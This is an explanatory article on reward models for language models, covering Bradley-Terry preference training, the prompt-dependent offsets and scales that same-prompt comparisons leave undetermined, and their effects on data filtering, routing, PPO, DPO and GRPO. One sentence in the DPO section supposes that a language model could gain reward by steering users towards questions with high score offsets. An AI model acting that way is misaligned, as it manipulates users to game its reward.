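# Can reward models compare responses written for different prompts?

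## What does a reward model learn from, and when must it compare different prompts?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. The prompt, x, is a request to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It may be a question, an essay to shorten or a program to repair. The response, y, is the text the language model returns. Developers write the score as r(x, y). They use it when they need more judgements of quality than people could supply, especially in training language models.

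A reward model learns its scores from human choices. Listing everything that makes an answer good and marking each response on every item would be laborious, as Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. Developers therefore usually show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The annotator's answer is called a preference label. In an early example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sampled several summaries of a Reddit post and had people pick the better of two. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. To save time, they showed each contractor between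 four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. In a ranking of nine, each response is compared with eight others, all written for the same prompt.

People often disagree about such pairs. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a method for turning choices into scores has to handle conflicting labels.

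### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers normally start from an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. They then need a rule that connects two scores with a choice. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, derives the usual rule from a model of paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength, pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this ratio into a function of the difference between the scores. For two responses to one prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula reads:

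P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives y₁ a score of 2 and y₂ a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that y₁ wins 73 times in 100. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when the difference is 2, and 0.95 when it is 3.

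Training consists of making the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response))

and developers average it over the data set. If the annotator chose y₁ in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose y₂, against the prediction, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step nudges the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. That force is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already separates widely, and in the right direction, hardly move it.

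*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one consistent interpretation of this probability. It assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under those assumptions, the formula holds exactly, and 0.73 is the share of annotators who would choose y₁. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve, which psychologists know as Thurstone's model.

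The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Before using its reward model, the InstructGPT team shifted all the scores by a single constant so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero. This fixed the zero point for the whole scale, but because every prompt's scores moved by the same amount, any arbitrary offset between one prompt's scores and another's remained.

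Several refinements of the loss still work on differences among answers to one prompt. Llama 2's loss includes a margin, so a response rated 5 has to outscore one rated 2 by more than it has to outscore one rated 4. Other researchers have fitted whole rankings at once with the Plackett-Luce model, which is the same as Bradley-Terry when there are only two items.

Some reward models learn from labels or ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs. Lambert describes outcome reward models for tasks with checkable answers, which learn from a "correct" or "incorrect" label on each response and estimate the probability that it is correct. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) focuses on six released reward models, three trained on numerical ratings of single responses and three on pairs. Unlike a preference label, a rating of 3 out of 4 is at least supposed to mean the same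 thing for every prompt. However, the most common type of reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, is trained on pairs.

### Players in a league and answers to prompts

People have long used the Bradley-Terry model to rank sports teams and chess players, and it works well for that. Sun and colleagues compared this use with ranking responses and found that the two have little in common beyond the formula.

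Their example of the classical use is Chatbot Arena, a website where the players are language models and people vote after comparing the answers of two of them. In the data they cite, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. The organisers want one score for each of these models and don't need to predict the score of a model that has never appeared. In theory, good estimates for N players paired at random require at least on the order of N log N matches. The best known methods need somewhat more, on the order of N (log N)³, and the Arena has more than enough matches for them.

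In reward modelling, the player is a prompt together with a response. Each player typically plays only one match, so N players yield only N/2 comparisons. With two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, there are 2,000 players and 1,000 matches, whereas N log N is about 15,000, ignoring constant factors. A thousand matches are too few to estimate 2,000 separate scores. The scores would also be of little use, because the reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen.

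The solution is to base the score on features, as a sports analyst does when rating a new team. The analyst looks at features such as the team's line-up or funding, and uses past matches to learn how much each one counts. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to do this in the 1970s, at first by making the score a weighted sum of features. In a reward model, the features are a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and a neural network turns them into a score. The network uses the same weights for every text, so training on one pair affects its scores for all the others.

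This explains how a reward model can score a new response after so few comparisons. It also explains why the model will score a response to any prompt, which lets a user subtract one prompt's score from another's. Being able to calculate that difference doesn't show that it means anything. On their project page, Sun, Shen and Ton compare the situation to young footballers who play only against others from their own city. Someone who has studied every city's league table may have learned a good deal about what makes a footballer win, but players from different cities have never met, so it is unknown whether third place in one city beats first place in another. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should also compare responses across prompts, and they went on to test this proposal.

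### Uses that stay within one prompt

Many uses of reward scores only require comparing responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sort uses of reward scores by whether adding the same constant to every score for a prompt can change the resulting decision. If it cannot, the decision does not depend on comparing prompts.

In the simplest case, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to one prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues used this procedure to measure how much summaries improved as their reward model chose from larger batches. Best-of-n does not need the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula to be right, because any rule that ranks the responses in the same order picks the same winner. The standard benchmarks for reward models also mainly test this order, by counting how often the model gives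 the higher score to the response people preferred among responses to one prompt.

Comparing two language models by their average reward is also safe if both answered the same prompts, because a constant added to one prompt's scores shifts both averages equally. If one model answered mostly easy prompts and the other mostly hard ones, such constants could shift the averages by different amounts.

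Reinforcement learning, the use for which Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team built their reward models, mostly belongs here as well. The training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its responses earn more reward. A constant attached to a prompt goes to every response the model might give to that prompt, good or bad, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one to another. (It can make training noisier if the algorithm's estimate of the expected reward fails to absorb it.)

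### Uses that cross prompts

Filtering a training set is different. Developers often generate many responses to many prompts, keep the best according to a reward model, and train on those. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
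| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One rule keeps the best response in each row, which is best-of-n selection for each prompt. Another keeps the responses with the five highest scores in the whole table. The second rule takes two responses from prompt 3 (0.9 and 0.7), one each from prompts 1, 2 and 4, and none from prompt 5, whose best response scored 0.6. If we add 0.25 to all four scores for prompt 5, the order within each row stays the same, so the first rule selects the same responses. But prompt 5 now has scores of 0.85 and 0.75, and under the second rule those two responses replace the only one from prompt 1 and the second one from prompt 3. We could not use same-prompt preference labels to determine which of the two tables is right.

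Real filters work on a larger scale. In their main test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 454 with the highest scores, 30 percent of the total. A prompt could contribute anywhere from zero to four responses.

A fixed quality threshold raises the same problem, even when responses are scored one at a time and never ranked. Some services query several language models in turn and stop when a scoring model rates an answer acceptable. If a certain kind of prompt gets low scores regardless of the answer, the service will reject good answers and pay for further attempts, and if it gets high scores, the service will accept poor answers.

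Researchers also use thresholds to label single responses. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models for individual users, using a small number of comparisons from each user and a large pool of responses that nobody had compared with anything. For each user, the method fits a rising curve that converts a response's score into the probability that the user would have chosen it. It then labels high-probability responses good and low-probability ones bad, and leaves out those in between. Each label therefore depends on where the response's score falls on a curve fitted to many prompts. The paper gives the example of a reward model that scores the preferred and rejected answers 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a cut-off at 50 would label both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad, getting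 two of the four wrong. To prevent this, *PerSPL* adds a term to the training loss that keeps the scores for different prompts near a common centre.

Routing, the choice of which language model should answer a prompt, is a less clear-cut member of this group. Hasanaliyev and colleagues wanted to make that choice before any model had responded. For each of five language models, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt, averaged the reward scores, and fitted a simple predictor of that average from the prompt's text. Their basic router sends a new prompt to the model with the highest predicted average. This step compares models on a single prompt, so a constant common to all five would cancel. But the predictor is fitted to averages from many prompts together. If each prompt's scores included its own arbitrary constant, there might be no pattern to learn, and the average reward, in their words,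 "need not be learnable even in principle". A router trained only on which model won on each prompt avoids this problem, but it needs new comparisons between models whenever one joins the pool.

### An easy sum and a hard proof

A developer might use a reward model to filter a pool of responses for training. For example, one prompt asks for 17 + 25, and the response is "42". Another asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, and the response finds the right strategy and completes most of the argument, but one step does not follow. The reward model gives the sum 3.1 and the proof 2.4, and the developer can keep only one.

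Best-of-n selection would never compare these two responses, and in the usual kind of training data no annotator would have compared them either. Going by the scores, the filter should keep the sum. That may be right, because the sum is flawless and the proof is not. But 3.1 may be a middling score for simple arithmetic, and 2.4 may be far above what most attempts at the theorem would earn, in which case the filter will fill the training set with easy questions. Does the gap of 0.7 contain any information about which response is better, and what would "better" mean between answers to such different requests?

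## What do same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined?

The gap of 0.7 between the sum and the proof could have been 7 or −7, and the scores would have fitted the training labels just as well. To see why, take any reward function r(x, y), choose an amount c(x) for each prompt, and define a second reward function r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The amounts can be positive or negative and can vary from prompt to prompt in any pattern. For two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

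σ(r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The likelihood of a data set is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the observed choices. These probabilities are the same under r and r′, so both have the same likelihood on any set of same-prompt comparisons, however large. The same holds for whole rankings under the Plackett-Luce model.

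Conversely, if two reward functions r and r′ give the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt x, they differ only by a prompt offset. Because σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal reward differences, so r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Rearranging gives r′(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁) = r′(x, y₂) − r(x, y₂), so r′ − r is the same for every response to the prompt. Even unlimited same-prompt data would therefore determine the reward differences within each prompt but not the offsets.

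*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and describes the resulting ambiguity as well known. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition and concludes that developers should avoid comparing scores across prompts, because a suitable prompt-dependent offset can reverse any such comparison.

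For example, a filter might keep the top half of a pool that contains two responses to prompt A and two to prompt B.

| Response | Original score | Score with 3 added to B |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

In both columns, the scores of each prompt's two responses differ by 1, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A1 to A2 and B1 to B2 with probability 0.73. But the filter keeps A1 and A2 in the first column and B1 and B2 in the second. With an offset between 0.5 and 2.5, it would keep A1 and B1. The offset changes how many responses the filter keeps from each prompt, although the filter always takes a prompt's better response first.

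The ambiguity is even larger in reward models for individual users, because each prompt can have a different offset for each user. Xu and colleagues write this offset as c(x, u), where x is the prompt and u is the user.

### Comparisons as a graph

We can count the free constants by drawing a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that an annotator has compared. In ordinary preference data, every line joins two responses to the same prompt. If each prompt's responses are all connected to one another, directly or through other responses, K prompts form K separate clusters. All the scores in a cluster can shift by the same amount without affecting the other clusters, so there are K free constants. The InstructGPT rankings, for example, covered 33,000 prompts and left 33,000 constants free.

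Now suppose that annotators compare A2 with B1. The predicted probability is σ(r(A2) − r(B1)), which changes if B's scores shift and A's do not. The comparison therefore joins the two clusters and reduces the number of free constants to K − 1. Joining all the clusters takes K − 1 comparisons, each between clusters that are not yet connected, or 32,999 for the InstructGPT prompts. No comparison can remove the last constant, because adding the same amount to every score leaves every difference unchanged. This constant does not affect which responses a filter keeps if it keeps a fixed fraction of the pool.

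Statisticians fix this last constant by convention, either setting one object's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. If one object's score is set to zero instead and that object has been in few comparisons, the uncertainty about it carries over to every other score.

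*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same count in a more general setting. It studies an agent that passes through a series of states and collects reward along the way. The starting state corresponds to a prompt, and the path from it corresponds to a response. Potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward function, shifts the total reward of each path by an amount that depends only on its starting state, so it is equivalent to a prompt offset. Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges also compare paths with different starting states, then with unlimited data this amount must be the same for every starting state, so only a single constant is left undetermined.

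### Why one linking comparison is too few

Once the clusters are joined, a developer could identify the offsets with unlimited labels on the linking pairs, but may not be able to estimate them from the labels available.

Suppose one annotator compares B1 with A2 and prefers B1. If c is the offset added to B's original scores, the model gives this choice a probability of σ(0.5 + c − 1.0), or σ(c − 0.5). This probability is 0.38 when c is 0, 0.92 when c is 3, and 0.9999 when c is 10. The likelihood keeps rising as c grows, so c has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

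In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for a finite and unique estimate in the original Bradley-Terry model, where each object has its own score. As Wu, Junker and Niezink explain, however the objects are divided into two non-empty groups, some object in each group must have beaten some object in the other. Equivalently, if each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any object to any other. The single link between A and B fails this test because the arrow runs only from B to A. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), which also credits Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929, notes that a connected graph does not guarantee the condition, which can be checked only after seeing the results. When the condition fails, some estimated probabilities can reach 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan note in *The existence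 of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

The problem goes away if annotators disagree on the linking pair. If four people compare B1 with A2 and three choose B1, the best estimate of the offset c satisfies σ(c − 0.5) = 3/4, which gives c = 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.6. B1 then scores 2.1 and B2 scores 1.1, so the filter keeps B1 and A1. This estimate is still very rough, because even if the gaps within A and B are known exactly, its standard error is about 1.2 and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.9. That range includes offsets at which the filter would keep both of A's responses, both of B's, or one of each. With 100 labels split in the same proportion, the standard error would be 0.23.

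Ordinary preference data usually fail Ford's condition even within a single prompt. If a pair has only one label, the chosen response has never lost, and the likelihood rises as the gap between the two scores grows. A ranking of nine responses also fails the condition, because the top response has never lost. If every response had its own score, training would widen these gaps without limit. Reward models avoid this mainly because they predict scores from shared features. A change that widens the gap for one pair also changes the predictions for other pairs, where annotators may have made the opposite choice. Stopping training early and penalising large weights also keep the scores finite.

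### The unit of measurement

An offset determines where a prompt's scores start. The amount of quality that one point represents may also differ between prompts. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a point depends on how consistently judges choose the same response. A one-point gap means that they choose the higher-scored response 73 percent of the time.

Judges may be more consistent on some prompts than on others. Let q(x, y) be the quality of a response, and let b(x) be the consistency of judgements about prompt x. The formula becomes

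P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(b(x) × [q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)])

Suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses whose quality differs by 1. If b(x) is 2 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second, the better response wins with probability 0.88 on the first and 0.62 on the second. A standard reward model has no b(x), so it would learn score gaps of 2 and 0.5, even though the quality gaps are equal. The labels identify only the product of b(x) and the quality gap, so a probability of 0.88 could come from a gap of 1 with b(x) equal to 2, or from a gap of 4 with b(x) equal to 0.5.

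There is good reason to expect such variation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that preference data mix subjects that differ in how hard they are to judge, and compares this to rating players of chess, Go and poker in one system. It suggests adding a learned variance term to the Bradley-Terry model. However, same-prompt labels cannot separate that term from the quality gap without a further assumption, such as a limit on how the variance may depend on the prompt. Sun and colleagues' derivation includes a noise scale that divides the gap (the inverse of b here), and they note that the scores can absorb it. If the noise scale differs between prompts, absorbing it gives each prompt's scores their own unit.

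Scores for different prompts can still be in different units after the offsets are corrected. Suppose two prompts each have one response of quality 0.5 and one of quality −0.5, and the reward model's scores average zero for each prompt. If b is 2 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second, the first prompt's responses score 1 and −1, while the second's score 0.25 and −0.25. A filter that keeps the top quarter of these four responses selects the first prompt's better response, and a filter that drops the bottom quarter removes its worse one. The second prompt's responses are equally good and bad, but their scores fall between the other two because judges were less consistent about them.

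One linking pair can fix an offset but not the units, no matter how many people judge it. To fix the units for A, annotators would have to compare both A1 and A2 with B1. If all judgements across the two prompts are equally consistent, the difference between the log-odds of those two comparisons measures the gap between A1 and A2 in a unit that does not depend on A. Comparing B2 with A1 as well would do the same for B.

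Comparisons would leave even more undetermined if judges always chose the better response. The labels would then give only the order of the responses, and applying any increasing function to one prompt's scores would fit them equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons contain more information than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart two options are. Their proof assumes the same noise level for all comparisons, which rules out a b(x) that varies.

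Even within one prompt, the score gap between two responses has a fixed size only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when they do not, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developers sampled. Suppose annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 1 to response 3, each with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. The fitted gap between responses 1 and 3 will be close to 4.4, the sum of two gaps, if most comparisons involve response 2, and close to 2.2 if response 2 is rare. Two prompts with identical preferences could therefore get different score gaps just because the responses came from different language models.

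### What a network settles on

A trained reward model has no free constants left, since it returns a definite score for every response. Its offsets are a by-product of learning, and a simple linear model shows where they come from. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of three features:

r = w₁ × (share of facts that are correct) + w₂ × (length of the response) + w₃ × (1 if the prompt is about arithmetic, 0 otherwise)

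The third feature has the same value for both responses in any same-prompt comparison, so it cancels. The labels therefore don't affect w₃, which stays at its starting value or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. The labels do determine w₁ and w₂, and the model then applies those weights across prompts. If annotators tend to choose the longer of two answers to the same question, w₂ will be positive. Answers to arithmetic questions are usually short, so they will then get lower scores than essays.

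The resulting offsets are right if each feature has the same weight for every prompt and nothing that varies only between prompts affects quality. Under these assumptions, the model can identify a common scale without linking comparisons, provided the responses vary enough within prompts. We can use same-prompt labels to test whether length matters more for some prompts than for others, but not whether w₃ should be zero.

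A neural network doesn't keep such features separate. Each training step on one pair changes the scores of many other responses. This usually changes their offsets too, and the loss doesn't correct those offset changes. Two training runs could therefore produce identical predictions for every same-prompt pair but different results about which prompts have better responses. The main theorem of Sun and colleagues bounds the error in predicted preference probabilities, so for a model trained only on same-prompt pairs, it doesn't guarantee anything about comparisons between prompts. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about using a learned reward in an environment that shares few states with the training one. They write that the reward there will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Experiments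 are needed to find out how large the offsets of real reward models are and whether they track quality.

### Why the offset cancels in policy training

Skalse and colleagues also give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. An application tolerates the ambiguity if it gives the same result for any two reward functions that can't be distinguished using the data. The filter above fails this test, while reinforcement learning of a language model passes it, at least in theory.

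In this kind of training, the language model is called a policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The algorithm changes the model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward, known as the policy gradient. For one prompt, this direction is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x), where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the weights. Adding c(x) to the reward adds this term:

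c(x) × Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = c(x) × Σ ∇π(y | x) = c(x) × ∇1 = 0

The middle step holds because the rate of change of log π is the rate of change of π divided by π. The last step holds because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, whatever the weights are.

Developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and multiply it by a constant β. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

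π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β), and the two factors cancel. All equivalent reward functions therefore lead to the same best policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues built on this result, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the reward. This selects the member of each equivalence class for which π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) sums to 1 over the responses to each prompt. In the example with prompts A and B, suppose the reference model gives each prompt's two responses a probability of one half, and β is 1. DPO's ideal rewards are then 0.38 and −0.62 for both prompts,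 with or without the extra 3. The zero point of these rewards is definite, but only by convention. If both of A's responses were much better than both of B's, the DPO rewards would not change.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that the equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning depends on assumptions that often fail in practice, including that the models can represent the ideal solutions exactly. The offset c(x) cancels even without those assumptions, because adding it to the reward changes the training objective by the average of c(x) over prompts, which is the same for every policy. This requires that the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. If a reward model scores each turn of a conversation separately, a language model could gain reward by steering the user towards questions with high offsets.

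### Where the offset returns

These results concern averages over all possible responses, but training uses samples. Suppose a policy gives B1 and B2 equal probability and has a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of choosing B1. The rate of change of log π is then 0.5 for B1 and −0.5 for B2. With the original scores of 0.5 and −0.5, either response produces an update of 0.25 towards B1. After adding 3 to both scores, a sample of B1 produces an update of 1.75, and a sample of B2 produces an update of −1.25. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.5. Reducing the typical error of the sample average to 0.25, the size of the average update, takes 36 samples.

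Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, can remove this noise, but a single baseline for all prompts leaves each prompt's offset in place. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, learns a separate value function V(x) to predict each prompt's expected reward. PPO's advantage, the reward minus this prediction, is unaffected by the offset only if V has learned the offset exactly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues prove that PPO runs with equivalent reward functions and the same initial V can produce different updates. Rafailov and colleagues warn that omitting the prompt-level term can make training unstable, and that a learned value function can be hard to train.

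Wu, Zhu and colleagues propose P3O, an algorithm that samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so any offset the two rewards share cancels. In a test on questions from users, the language model GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57 percent of the time. P3O also has no value function and makes its updates per response instead of per token, so we cannot attribute the improvement to cancelling the offset alone.

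PPO also limits how much one round of updates can change a response's probability. It stops raising the probability of a response with a positive advantage once that probability has grown by a set fraction, and a corresponding limit applies to lowering the probability when the advantage is negative. An uncorrected offset of 3 changes B2's advantage from −0.5 to 2.5, so PPO tries to raise the probability of both responses. Without the limit, B1 would still gain probability from B2 on average because its advantage is larger. With the limit, PPO stops raising B1's probability once it reaches the limit but keeps raising B2's, which moves probability back to the worse response.

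Any curved transformation of the scores has a similar effect. Suppose a developer passes each score through σ to keep rewards between 0 and 1. B's original scores become 0.62 and 0.38, a gap of 0.24. If 3 is added first, they become 0.97 and 0.92, a gap of 0.05. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the best policy produces B1 92 percent of the time with the original scores and 61 percent with the shifted ones. Capping the scores at 2 instead would make the shifted scores of B1 and B2 equal but leave the original scores unchanged.

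### Dividing by the spread of each prompt's scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes c(x), and the division removes b(x). Scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.51 and 0.49. But the division also discards any real information about how much the responses to a prompt differ, so a trivial difference can influence training as much as a large one.

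Most research on this division concerns tasks where an automatic checker scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The rewards in these tasks already have a common zero and unit, and the division changes how much each prompt counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because rewards on questions that are very easy or very hard for the model have small standard deviations, which gives those questions extra weight. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

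*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how dividing by the standard deviation changes a group's influence. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation s is √(k(G − k)) / G. For a given contrast between right and wrong answers, the size of the update is proportional to s under GRPO and to s² under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. In a group of eight with four correct answers, s is 0.50 and s² is 0.25. With seven correct answers, they are 0.33 and 0.11. The group with seven correct answers therefore has 66 percent of the influence of the evenly split group under GRPO, and 44 percent under Dr. GRPO.

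In the seven-to-one split, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong answer in an even split, but the update as a whole is still largest when the group splits evenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the same seven-to-one example and describes GRPO as giving most emphasis to prompts that are almost decided. That description is accurate for the one wrong answer but not for the whole update.

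Bay and Yearick also estimated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, dividing by the standard deviation raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the total training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In their simulated training run on 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. Removing the division to correct the bias can therefore also mean losing progress on those prompts.

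## What would make an answer to one prompt better than an answer to another?

Suppose a developer wants to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, which ordinary preference data lack. The developer asks an annotator whether "42" is a better answer to 17 + 25 than an incomplete proof is to a request to prove a theorem. The annotator would first have to know what "better" means. It could mean that the answer would satisfy the person who asked, that it is good compared with other attempts at the same prompt, or that more depends on it.

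We can add two more answers to the example. A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler, and the response gives the right dose but puts it after several paragraphs of general advice. Someone else asks for a birthday card verse and gets a cheerful, ordinary one. The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Readers it would satisfy | Other attempts it beats (ties count half) | Worth to the user, compared with no answer |
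|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | 99% | 50% | $0.01 |
| Medicine dose | 80% | 30% | $40 |
| Birthday verse | 70% | 60% | $2 |
| Proof with a gap | 20% | 95% | $15 |

Ranking the answers by satisfaction gives the order sum, medicine, verse, proof. Ranking them against other attempts gives proof, verse, sum, medicine, and ranking them by what the answer is worth gives medicine, proof, verse, sum. The order in the second column also depends on how we make the comparison. The sum is only average among attempts because nearly every attempt at 17 + 25 gives 42, but it would come first if we measured how close each answer comes to the best possible one.

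Each column needs different data. For the first, annotators could rate single responses against the same standard for every prompt. Such ratings miss small differences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* points out that two responses can both earn a 3 for helpfulness on a five-point scale even though one is preferable. The second column needs only same-prompt comparisons and an agreed pool of attempts, though a weaker pool would make every answer look better. For the third, someone has to judge what is at stake.

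Which column to use depends on the purpose. A service that stops querying models once it has an acceptable answer needs the first column. A developer who wants a training set to include unusually good work on hard problems may prefer the second, and would then keep the proof and drop the sum.

### Levels and improvements

Ranking the sum against the proof compares levels, r(x₁, y₁) and r(x₂, y₂). A developer might instead ask whether repairing the proof would be a bigger gain than moving the medicine dose to the top of its answer. This compares two improvements:

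r(x₁, y₁′) − r(x₁, y₁) and r(x₂, y₂′) − r(x₂, y₂)

If a reward model adds a constant to every score for one prompt, that can change which of two answers to different prompts scores higher. It can't change which prompt saw the larger improvement from one answer to another, because the constant cancels when the two scores for the same prompt are subtracted. If the unit of the scores varies by prompt, both comparisons can be reversed, because the unit multiplies the whole difference.

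Welfare economists face the same problem with people in place of prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much one gains with how much the other loses. If everyone's welfare has the same unit but each person's scale has its own zero, we can rank policies by total welfare, as utilitarians do, but not by the welfare of the worst-off person, because that requires comparing how well off different people are.

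For example, suppose model P scores 3 on one prompt and 1 on another, while model Q scores 2 and 1.5. P has the higher total (4 against 3.5), but Q has the higher minimum (1.5 against 1). If we add 5 to both models' scores on the second prompt, P still leads by 0.5 in total, but now it also has the higher minimum (3 against 2). If we instead triple the original scores on the second prompt, Q has the higher total (6.5 against 6). So when two models are compared by their average reward on the same prompts, adding a constant to both models' scores on one prompt doesn't change which model is ahead, but rescaling those scores can.

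Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds for cardinal scores (numbers whose differences are meaningful) if both the zero and the unit can differ from person to person. The theorem applies when there are more than two options and a rule turns every possible set of individual scores into a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only the scores for those two. Such a rule must let one person's preferences override everyone else's. If prompts take the place of people and models are the options, a single prompt would decide which model is best.

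### Why wins on each prompt cannot pick the best model

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves an impossibility result about training on ordinal labels, which record which of two responses is better but not by how much.

Two language models might give different answers to only two prompts. On a health question, model A corrects a factual error that model B makes. On a request for a cover letter, B's style is better. Annotators will label A's answer better on the first prompt and B's better on the second.

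Suppose two developers agree with both labels. One runs a health service and values the correction at 10 and the better style at 1, so they prefer A. The other sells a writing assistant and values the correction at 1 and the style at 3, so they prefer B. Their ordinal data sets are identical, so a training algorithm that has to choose between A and B will make the same choice for both developers. One of them will get the wrong model, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix this.

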